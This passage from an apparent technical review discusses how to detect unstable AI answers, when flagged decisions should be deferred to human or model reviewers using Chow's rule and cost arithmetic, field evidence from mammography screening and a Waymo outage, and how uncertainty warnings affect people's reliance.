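A flag that has learned to recognize blur may fail on glare. DECOY's probe, for instance, fell to chance when a problem contained a kind of irrelevant detail absent from its training data. To test for this, one can leave each kind of noise out of training in turn and test on that kind, with the threshold fixed. Results should appear separately for each kind, since an average could hide a complete failure on one.

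The hospitals in Chapagai and colleagues' study provide a realistic test, although patients and labels changed along with the images. The researchers tried to identify false positives, where a classifier reported a disease that wasn't there. One measure was how much predictions disagreed across altered copies of an X-ray. Another was the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold, which needs only one run. The distance was the best single measure in five of six combinations of model and site, with an AUROC of 0.646 to 0.685. In the sixth, disagreement was only slightly better (0.616 against 0.607), so the extra runs for altered copies added almost nothing.

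They also tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. For one classifier, predictions with highlights on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital, after accounting for the other measures, though one might expect them to be more reliable. In Hanoi, they were more often right. An error detector that had learned the original hospital's pattern therefore did worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them.

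Herzog and colleagues tested ten detectors of malicious Android apps on 30 months of new apps, retraining the detectors every month. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps found with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector with the best F1 score never had the most reliable ranking of its own errors. For most detectors, declining to judge the least certain apps even lowered the F1 score on the rest. Herzog and colleagues set the threshold for declining using certainty scores from the previous six months, as one might in practice.

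### Benchmarks of abstention

UtilityBench, from October 2026, tests whether language models decline to answer when they should. Half of its 15,000 questions have a verifiable answer. The other half should be refused, for example because information is missing or a premise is false. A model gains 1 point for a correct answer or a proper refusal and loses 2 for refusing an answerable question. The penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Language models estimated these penalties by comparing questions four at a time, and people checked a selection.

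Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning switched off. Their summary score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Proper refusals | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 83.8% | 0.773 |
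| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.7% | 88.3% | 0.753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

Of the 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly but refused too rarely, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best overall score. This ranking depends partly on the mix of questions. Most services probably receive a far smaller share of unanswerable questions than this test does, and a more realistic mix would reward caution less.

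In all four models that Lei and colleagues compared with reasoning on and off, extended reasoning improved accuracy but also made the models more likely to answer questions they should have refused. In MiMo V2.5, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60.5 to 73.7 percent, but proper refusals fell from 82.1 to 57.6 percent, and the overall score fell. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the gain in accuracy outweighed the drop in proper refusals.

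These results provide little evidence about sensitivity to noise. Every model should refuse or correct a question with a false premise, but whether an answer is unstable depends on the model as well as the question. A model could refuse every unanswerable question and still give confident answers that change when a question is reworded. To test whether a model flags its unstable answers, a benchmark would need altered copies of each question and a record of which answers changed.

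### A minimum test

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) provides a good template for such a test, although it concerns confidence and not sensitivity. The model had to read clinical trials and say whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not significantly changed an outcome. Li registered four criteria for success and froze the model and its calibration before running it on the test questions. Because several questions could concern the same article, Li calculated the margins of error by resampling whole articles. The model was wrong on 7.3 percent of all questions and on 2.6 percent of the 80 percent it was most confident about. One weakness is that the test answers were public, so the base model may have seen them in training.

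A minimum test of a sensitivity flag could follow these steps:

1. Choose flips or errors as the target. If both matter, label and report them separately.
2. Register the perturbations, the number of copies and the criteria for success before testing.
3. Divide the data into training, tuning and test sets, with all versions of a question and all answers to it in the same set. Choose layers and thresholds on the tuning set.
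4. Define flips with perturbed copies that the flag hasn't used, and resubmit the original input equally often as a control.
5. Have people check a sample of the recorded flips for changes of meaning, and a sample of short and long answers for grading mistakes.
6. Compare the flag with answer length, token entropy, a classifier that reads only the question, and plain reruns that use the same amount of computation.
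7. Test on at least one kind of noise and one source of data that were absent from training, without changing the threshold.
8. Publish the whole risk-coverage curve. At the chosen threshold, give the share of flips caught, the false alarm rate, and the share of flags that would be true at the flip rate expected in use.
9. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole questions, and collect enough flips to make them small. At a 2 percent flip rate, 5,000 questions yield about 100 flips, which is enough to measure an 80 percent detection rate to within about 8 points.

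## When should a flagged decision go to someone else?

A flagged decision should go to someone else when the system's errors would be worse, on average, than the reviewer's errors plus the effort of review. If the flagged cases are as hard for the reviewer as for the system, review can make the results worse. Flagged cases can also arrive faster than people can review them, so a system that can't wait needs a safe action it can take without help.

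### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970. Suppose an error costs $L$, refusing to answer costs $r$, and the system's best answer has a probability $e$ of being wrong. Answering costs $eL$ on average, so the system should answer when

$$eL < r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad e < \frac{r}{L}$$

If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal, the system should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure. These penalties determine the system's operating point on the risk-coverage curve. For a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time, so refusing is never the better choice if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error.

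The system doesn't need to know its error probability exactly, but its confidence has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision when the threshold is 0.8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a system is overconfident only when it reports a healthy lung, that answer needs a higher threshold.

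Before acting on a sensitivity flag, the operator has to use cases with known answers to measure how often the system is wrong when none, one or two of its five copies flip. The count of flips alone doesn't give the probability of error.

### A reviewer who also makes mistakes

Chow's rule gives refusal a fixed cost, but a refused case usually goes to someone who charges for the work and sometimes gets it wrong. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert's cost is the expected loss from that expert's errors plus a fee, and the best policy sends every case to whoever has the lowest total. With one system and one reviewer, the system should defer when

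$$e_m L > r + e_h L$$

where $e_m$ and $e_h$ are the error probabilities of the system and the reviewer on that case, and $r$ is now the cost of the review.

Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $8, and the reviewer errs 5 percent of the time. A reviewed case costs $13 on average, $8 for the review and $5 for the reviewer's errors, so the system should defer any case it has more than a 13 percent chance of getting wrong. If the system flags 20 percent of its cases and is wrong on 30 percent of those and 4 percent of the rest, it should defer the flagged cases and decide the others itself.

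| Policy | Flagged cases | Other cases | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.2 × 30 = 6.0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 9.2 |
| Defer flagged cases, reviewer errs on 5% | 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Defer flagged cases, reviewer errs on 25% | 0.2 × 33 = 6.6 | 3.2 | 9.8 |

Deferral saves money in the second row and loses it in the third. The two policies cost the same when the reviewer errs on 22 percent of the flagged cases. Reviewing every case would cost 13, more than reviewing none. Even a free, perfect reviewer of the flagged cases couldn't reduce the average cost below 3.2, because no one would review the stable errors among the unflagged cases.

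The flag also doesn't distinguish between cases with different error rates. If the system is wrong 50 percent of the time on half of the flagged cases and 10 percent of the time on the other half, it should answer the second half itself, which lowers the average cost from 5.8 to 5.5.

The reviewer's error rate on the flagged cases matters most, and it may be much higher than on ordinary ones. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that Chow's rule, which defers when the system's confidence falls below a threshold, is the special case in which whoever takes over is always right. A single threshold also works if the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. Otherwise the system needs an estimate of which cases the reviewer handles better.

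### Training a model to defer

In learned deferral, a model learns from examples when to pass a case on, so nobody has to choose an uncertainty score and a threshold. In one version, a single model learns to predict and to defer at the same time. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces this version to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016. In the two-stage version, engineers first train the predictor in the usual way and then train a separate function to assign each input to an expert (*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, 2025).

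In both versions, the simplest approach adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. The actual cost jumps whenever the choice changes, which makes it hard to train on directly, so engineers replace it with a smooth substitute. One such loss is

$$\ell = -\log q_y - \beta \log q_{\text{defer}}$$

Here $q_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, $q_{\text{defer}}$ is the probability it assigns to deferring, and $\beta$ is a number the engineers choose. If the true probabilities of the classes are $\eta_1, \eta_2, \ldots$, the expected loss is lowest when $q_i = \eta_i/(1+\beta)$ and $q_{\text{defer}} = \beta/(1+\beta)$. The model therefore defers when $\beta$ is larger than the probability of the most likely class. With $\beta = 0.9$, it defers whenever that probability is below 90 percent, which is Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of 0.1.

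This holds for a perfectly trained model. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), Wundram and Baumgartner tested what happens in practice by comparing two learned methods with five uncertainty scores. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3 percent of which showed the disease. They removed the deferred images and calculated balanced accuracy on the rest by averaging the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on diseased eyes. If a method defers the right images, balanced accuracy should rise as it defers more.

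With both learned methods it rose at first, then began to fall at about 15 percent deferral in one case and 40 percent in the other. The two-stage method had learned a shortcut, deferring mainly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes in the cost setting also produced large changes in the share of images deferred. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that a model is very sure about most eyes when 97 percent of them are healthy, so raising $\beta$ from 0.95 to 0.99 could turn a few deferrals into many.

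With three of the uncertainty scores, accuracy rose as the system deferred more images, as it should. The simplest of the three was the network's output probability, which needs one run. Another, SWAG, draws ten versions of the network's weights from around the end of training and measures how much their predictions differ. With random dropout, however, accuracy fell steadily as the system deferred more images.

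Thresholds for the uncertainty scores were hard to set because the networks were overconfident, which put most scores close to zero. Lowering the threshold slightly sometimes made the system defer every image, and for one method the useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. An operator could avoid such jumps by deferring a fixed share of recent cases, such as the most uncertain 10 percent. But the system would still defer only 10 percent even if a faulty camera spoiled half the images.

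#### Unfamiliar images

Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added random noise, which did more damage than the blur. The learned methods became even more sensitive to the penalty set for deferring, and lowering that penalty sometimes made the one-stage method defer less. On noisy images, the two-stage method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. SWAG did best, and only SWAG and a Bayesian network, which learns a range for each weight, still deferred sensibly under noise.

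None of the methods classified photographs from a camera new to the models well enough for a test of deferral to make sense. A new camera is a more realistic source of unfamiliar data than added noise, so the results don't show that uncertainty scores would make deferral safe at a new clinic. The study also covers only one dataset and two learned methods. It measures accuracy on the images the system keeps, not how well doctors do on the ones it passes on.

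### Deferring to another model

A flagged decision can go to a second model, which is cheaper than a person and available at any hour. Li tested this in the pre-registered study of clinical trial reports described in the previous section. The main model had 4 billion parameters, was trained for the task and answered 92.69 percent of 1,218 questions correctly. It deferred to Google's Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model with no training on the task. Gemma ran with extended reasoning off and answered 87.52 percent correctly.

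| Share deferred | Least confident answers deferred | Random answers deferred | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.69% | 92.69% | 92.69% |
| 10% | 93.35% | 92.18% | 95.73% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.66% | 95.73% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 91.14% | 95.73% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 90.11% | 95.73% |

Deferring 10 percent of questions raised accuracy by 0.66 percentage points, or eight more right answers. There is no margin of error for this gain, and it could be due to chance. It would also have nearly doubled the computing cost, because Gemma cost $2.44 per 1,000 questions and the small model $0.30. Deferring 20 percent or more lowered accuracy, and deferring 30 percent or more was worse than deferring at random. A rule trained on other data to choose which questions to defer did no better than the confidence score.

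A reviewer's average error rate can mislead, because the questions sent to it may be harder than average. The small model was wrong on 26 percent of its 243 least confident answers. Gemma, the reviewer, was wrong on 12.5 percent of all questions but on 31 percent of those 243, which were hard for both models. Deferring them to Gemma would therefore have increased the number of errors.

Deferring to Gemma could in principle have raised accuracy, since Gemma was right on 37 of the 89 questions that the small model got wrong. But Gemma was also wrong on 100 that the small model got right, so a router would have to pick out the 37 very accurately. With a more accurate version of the small model, trained on more articles, deferring even 10 percent of questions lowered accuracy from 94.09 to 92.94 percent. Because of that result, Li decided before training the released model that it would defer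 nothing.

### When the routing decision is itself unstable

The decision to defer can change under perturbation, just as an answer can. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, studied this in systems that check whether an AI agent has followed the rules. A simple program can check some conditions, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but others need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. In an automated system, a language model often decides which conditions need judgment.

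Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions from sources including the EU AI Act, US financial guidance and the rules of a credit agent. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases and poorly on regulations. Rhodes then restated conditions without changing their meaning, either by having a language model paraphrase them or by using fixed templates to add neutral wording around the original. The table shows the percentage of conditions on which a model changed its label, first for borderline conditions and then clear ones.

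| Model | Paraphrases: borderline / clear | Templates: borderline / clear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28 / 6 | 33 / 5 |
| GPT-4o | 15 / 8 | 44 / 7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 25 / 8 | 13 / 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 / 10 | 20 / 27 |

Opus was unstable under both kinds of rewording, GPT-4o mainly under templates, and Sonnet mainly under paraphrases. Llama showed no clear effect. A router that looks stable under one kind of rewording may be unstable under another. Run-to-run variation probably explains little of this, because a rerun months later reproduced 97 to 99 percent of the labels from the three models that hadn't been updated. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

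Labeling a matter of judgment as a simple condition is worse than the reverse, because no reviewer ever sees it, while the reverse only leads to an unnecessary review. On the credit agent's rules, the four models made the worse mistake on 29 to 71 percent of the conditions that needed judgment. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations, where it made this mistake 1 percent of the time, but the least cautious on the agent's rules, so an operator can't assume that a model that is cautious on one set of rules will be cautious on another.

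A router that counts how often the answer flips is also unstable near its threshold. Suppose each altered copy of an input has a 30 percent chance of changing the answer, and the router defers if at least two of five copies do. It will defer such a case 47 percent of the time, so two identical cases will get different treatment about half the time. Using the same alterations whenever an input recurs would make the decision repeatable, but it would still depend on an arbitrary choice of alterations.

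If the error probabilities behind the threshold are accurate, this adds little expected loss, because answering and deferring have equal expected loss at the break-even point and nearly equal loss close to it. It can still be unfair if one of two similar applicants gets a human review and the other doesn't. With Rhodes's routers, a wrong choice near the threshold could add more loss, because their labels aren't based on the loss from each mistake.

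### Responses short of deferral

Before sending a decision to a reviewer, an operator can have the system rerun the question and take a majority vote, which is cheaper. If each run is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of five runs is right 84 percent of the time and a majority of nine 90 percent. At the cost example's threshold of a 13 percent error probability, the system should send the decision to the reviewer after one run or five, but answer after nine.

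By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when each run is usually wrong. If each run is right only 30 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right just 10 percent of the time, and the vote makes the wrong answer look well supported. On the questions that Kim and colleagues called semantic illusions, the typical success rate was below 30 percent. Before relying on votes, the operator should use labeled cases to check that the majority is usually right when the answers disagree.

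Voting among several models helps when they make different mistakes. Rhodes kept only the conditions that all four models labeled simple. On regulations, where the models' mistakes ran in opposite directions, 97 percent of these labels matched the study's reference labels, although the method found only 21 percent of the simple conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistake, only 83 percent matched. Repeated runs of one model did worse. When Rhodes had a model read the relevant facts five times, it made the same judgment every time in most cases, and its agreement with itself separated simple conditions from matters of judgment no better than chance, though the test covered only 20 conditions.

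Averaging over altered inputs can make a model's calibration worse. Li averaged each answer with the model's answer to the same question with the two treatments swapped. The swap should turn "increased" into "decreased", but the model reversed only 67 percent of such answers. The averaging raised its expected calibration error by almost 5 percentage points. Altered copies help only if the model handles them about as well as the original.

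If the noise is in the input, the system can clean the input or ask for a better one, for example by asking a patient to hold still for a second scan. Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes a tool called TRUECAM that cleans microscope images of lung tumors. It rejects images unsuited to the task and removes uninformative regions, such as poorly stained tissue, before the model classifies the rest. Cleaning can also remove evidence. For example, a filter that smooths an X-ray may erase the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Operators should therefore test whether cleaning improves accuracy as well as stability.

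Asking the user makes sense when a question has two meanings. Suppose asking costs 1 and settles some of the flagged cases correctly, while the rest go to the reviewer at an expected cost of 13 each. Asking first saves money if it settles more than one case in 13. If the question was clear and the problem was in the model, asking only wastes the user's time.

Some flips point to a problem that the operator can fix permanently. In the QCon San Francisco talk *LLM Flip-Flops* (2026), Dianhuan Lin, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, discusses security systems that alternate between classifying the same activity as malicious and benign. Lin says these reversals cluster where evidence is incomplete or policies are ambiguous, and recommends using them to decide which policy to clarify, which label to correct or where to ask an expert. This is a practitioner's advice, without published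 measurements, but clarifying a policy can settle every later case of the same kind instead of only the one under review.

### Evidence from breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides the best field evidence on deferral, because many programs already have two radiologists read every mammogram and record the outcome. The systems studied there defer based on the AI's confidence or how suspicious it rates the image, not on whether its answer flips when the input is perturbed, but the question of who should decide is the same.

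*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (RSNA, 2025) summarizes a retrospective study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in *Radiology*. They used 41,469 Dutch screening exams, half to set thresholds and half for testing. The AI gave each exam a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score. It decided the 38 percent of exams on which it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. This strategy would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women for further tests per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when two radiologists read every exam. The whole dataset contained only 332 cancers found at screening, so the test couldn't rule out a small drop in cancer detection.

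The AI was more accurate on the exams it scored as certain, with an AUROC for cancer of 0.96, compared with 0.87 on the rest. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. The AI alone would have made 19 percent of the decisions to recall a woman, although most women prefer at least one radiologist to look at their images. Verboom suggests that radiologists could review those recalls too. By these figures, they would then read only four or five more exams per 1,000.

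A much larger study in everyday practice kept people involved in every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI marked 56.7 percent of exams as normal, and raised an alert if a radiologist dismissed an exam it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment.

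Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among exams that the AI had marked as normal. In a hypothetical calculation where nobody read those exams, the detection rate was still 16.7 percent above the rate without AI, compared with 17.6 percent in the actual study.

Cases that the AI never refers can still contain cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70 percent of Norwegian exams that an AI scored as least suspicious. They contained 1.8 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 34.5 percent of those diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists had also missed the cancers diagnosed between screenings, so leaving these exams to the AI would not have caused those misses. But if the AI had referred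 only the other 30 percent, no one would have had a second chance to find them.

#### Reviewers' time

The share of cases that a system handles alone overstates the time it saves, because those cases tend to be quick ones. In the German study, radiologists using the AI averaged 39 seconds on exams marked normal and 67 seconds on others. The AI marked 59 percent of their exams as normal, but those took up only about 46 percent of their reading time. Exams that triggered an alert had a median reading time of 99 seconds, compared with 16 for those marked normal.

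A flag can also add work. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI selected 1,345 exams, 12.4 percent of the total, for an additional human review. These reviews led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 122 reviews. About 90 percent of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. With a stricter threshold, the AI would have selected 896 exams, including 10 of the 11 cancers, so the other 449 reviews took roughly seven hours and led to one more diagnosis.

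Readers dismissed more than half of the flagged exams after comparing them with each woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use. A patient's history can settle a case when the image is ambiguous, and access to it is probably the best reason to expect a person to do better on flagged cases. Someone who has only the same image may not be able to resolve it either.

When reviewers are short of time, the break-even threshold is not enough to decide which cases they should see. If 200 cases an hour are worth reviewing and there is time for 100, reviewers should get the 100 with the largest expected savings. In the cost example, reviewing a case saves 37 on average if the system errs 50 percent of the time and only 2 if it errs 15 percent of the time, so the 15 percent case should be reviewed only if no case with larger expected savings is waiting.

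### Systems that can't wait

A backlog grows quickly when many systems meet the same problem at once. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests an hour and normally receives 80. If the number doubles to 160, after one hour 60 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than half an hour. Attackers or a power cut can cause such a surge.

On a Saturday in December 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. The company then paused the service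 and had its cars pull over and park.

Each request may have been sensible by itself, but the cost rule treats cases as independent, and here every additional request delayed the others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis also blocked one another, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. This is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that cars could lose contact with remote staff during an earthquake, flood or fire.

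For systems such as self-driving cars, the penalty for a review has to include the harm from waiting, and the options have to include a fallback that works without a connection. Suppose a review normally has a penalty of 13, a delay in traffic adds 30, and pulling over has a penalty of 20. The car should then pull over unless the penalty from its own error would be below 20 on average. The right fallback depends on the situation. Pulling over is usually safe on a quiet street, but stopping in the middle of an intersection may be more dangerous than driving on slowly. A car should therefore request help early enough, and limit its wait enough, that it can still carry out its fallback safely if no answer comes.

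Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the load on its staff when they are busiest, because the cars will decide more cases themselves. Whether that is safe depends on how often the confirmation requests prevented a mistake, and Waymo's account gives no figure for this.

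## When and how should a system disclose that its answer is unstable?

A system should disclose that an answer is unstable when the warning lets the reader check the answer or choose a safer course. It should also say what made the answer change and what to check next. In experiments, though, expressions of uncertainty have changed people's trust in AI more reliably than they have improved their decisions. The legal texts discussed below mostly concern a system's general reliability, and none expressly requires a warning on an individual unstable answer.

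A radiologist who learns that a system's finding changed when the prompt was reworded can look at the X-ray again. A loan applicant who learns the same about a rejection can't act on it unless the lender offers a review. For loan decisions, the warning is more useful to the lender's staff, who can use the cost rule from the previous section to decide whether a review is worthwhile.

### Four forms of disclosure

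Suppose a system answers yes when asked whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. When the question is reworded five ways, it answers no to two of the versions, both formally phrased. The system could disclose this in four ways.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Hedge in words | "I'm not sure, but this looks like a collapsed lung." |
| Number | "Collapsed lung: yes. Three of five rewordings gave the same answer." |
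| Competing answers | "Yes to the original question and three rewordings. No to two rewordings." (Both lists of questions follow.) |
| What would change the answer | "Yes, but the answer becomes no when the question is phrased formally. Check the edge of the lung yourself." |

A hedge is quick to read but imprecise. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 percent for "I'm pretty confident it's". The rates are all multiples of 4 percent, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Even so, a designer who treats the last two phrases as synonyms could get very different behavior from users.

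A number is more exact but easy to misread. A doctor who saw "60 percent" would probably take it as the chance of a collapsed lung, when it is only the share of rewordings that produced the same answer. That share is also a rough estimate, since agreement on three of five rewordings is compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent.

Showing the competing answers lets readers apply their own knowledge. Most readers can see that "Queens, New York" and "New York City" don't conflict, and a cancer specialist will know that KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D do conflict. But a long list of free-text answers takes time to read, and someone who can't judge between them may pick the first.

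The fourth form gives the clearest guidance because the right response depends on the cause. If a slightly brighter image changes the answer, a new exposure may help. If only changes in wording affect the answer, a new image is unlikely to help, and the doctor should disregard the system's answer and read the existing image. But the statement has to come from recorded tests, because models are poor at predicting which edits will change their answers, and a model asked to explain its own instability may invent a reason.

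The experiments below tested hedges, numbers and highlighted words but not the last two forms, so the case for those two rests on reasoning. They tested expressions of uncertainty in general, not warnings that an answer had changed under perturbation.

### Trust and decisions

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A warning can reduce both without improving decisions, because people who doubt every answer equally will reject right answers along with wrong ones. Many of the studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews therefore measure over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right ones).

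Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

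Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a similar experiment with 192 people, again using eight medical questions and four wrong answers. They showed uncertainty as one number for the whole response, a number for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct |
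|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No hedge | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | One number | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Number for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

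Only first-person hedges significantly improved participants' accuracy, by 8.9 percentage points. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, on right and wrong answers alike, so the gain doesn't show that people can use a warning to pick out the bad answers. Participants in the first-person group did about as well on questions without a hedge (73.6 percent) as on those with one (75.7 percent). The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful in general. That helped because the search engine was wrong half the time, and people who never saw its answers got 74.2 percent right. If the search engine had been right 95 percent of the time, people who replaced its answers with their own research would probably have done worse.

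First-person hedges also lowered participants' willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although their beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly changed. A company could lose customers by adding a warning that improves their decisions. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce willingness, but their effect on accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant.

In the 2026 experiment, no display improved accuracy, and some had unwanted effects. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each reasoning step lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5, yet these people also checked less, and their rate of clicking on links fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer without outside sources. With 48 people in each group, the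 experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. The model also produced the scores itself, and such scores are often overconfident, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to an accurate flag.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read answers from three older models and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

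In a second experiment, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

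*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which people struggled with the same cases on which the AI had low confidence. A warning should therefore come with a way to check the answer, such as the original image or a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly, so sources need checking too.

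### Too many warnings

A warning on every answer doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. People still accept wrong answers from chatbots that always display a notice saying they can make mistakes. Selective warnings can also become too common. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model with a 25 percent error rate would have to withhold over half of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5 percent. If it instead showed all the answers it would have withheld, each with a warning, at least 60 of every 100 answers would carry one.

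Doctors often override software warnings about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit can extend to important ones. A 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians by Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may differ in other ways.

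False alarms also take time to check. The flag from the section on testing marks 1,140 of 10,000 answers, and 160 of those are unstable. If each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes 38 hours, or about 14 minutes for every unstable answer found.

Warnings can be rarer and more useful if they appear only when they conflict with what the user is about to do, as the alerts did in the German breast screening study. A system that reads X-rays could wait for the doctor's own reading and disclose that its answer is unstable only if the doctor was about to rely on that answer.

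### When there is no warning

If some answers carry a warning, people may take the others as verified. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In an experiment with 5,271 people, those who saw warnings on some false headlines judged the headlines without warnings to be more accurate than did people who saw no warnings.

One participant in Kim and colleagues' study reported assuming that confident answers were mostly correct, but hedging had no clear effect on how often people agreed with unhedged answers on average. The rate was 79.5 percent among people who saw first-person hedges on other answers, 84.7 percent among those who saw impersonal hedges, and 80.9 percent among those who saw no hedges.

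The assumption would be especially misleading for an instability flag because some wrong answers are stable. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a flag that marked all 10 unstable ones would still leave 14 wrong answers among the 90 unmarked.

Putting warnings on some false headlines can make people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, this effect disappeared when some true headlines were labelled "verified", because people no longer had to guess what a missing label meant. A system could likewise give every answer a status, such as "unchanged in five rewordings", "changed in two of five" or "not tested". It shouldn't call a stable answer "verified", since repeating an answer doesn't show that it is right.

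### How readily current models decline to answer

The firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models decline to answer factual questions when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions, each asked once. The main measure of guessing, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

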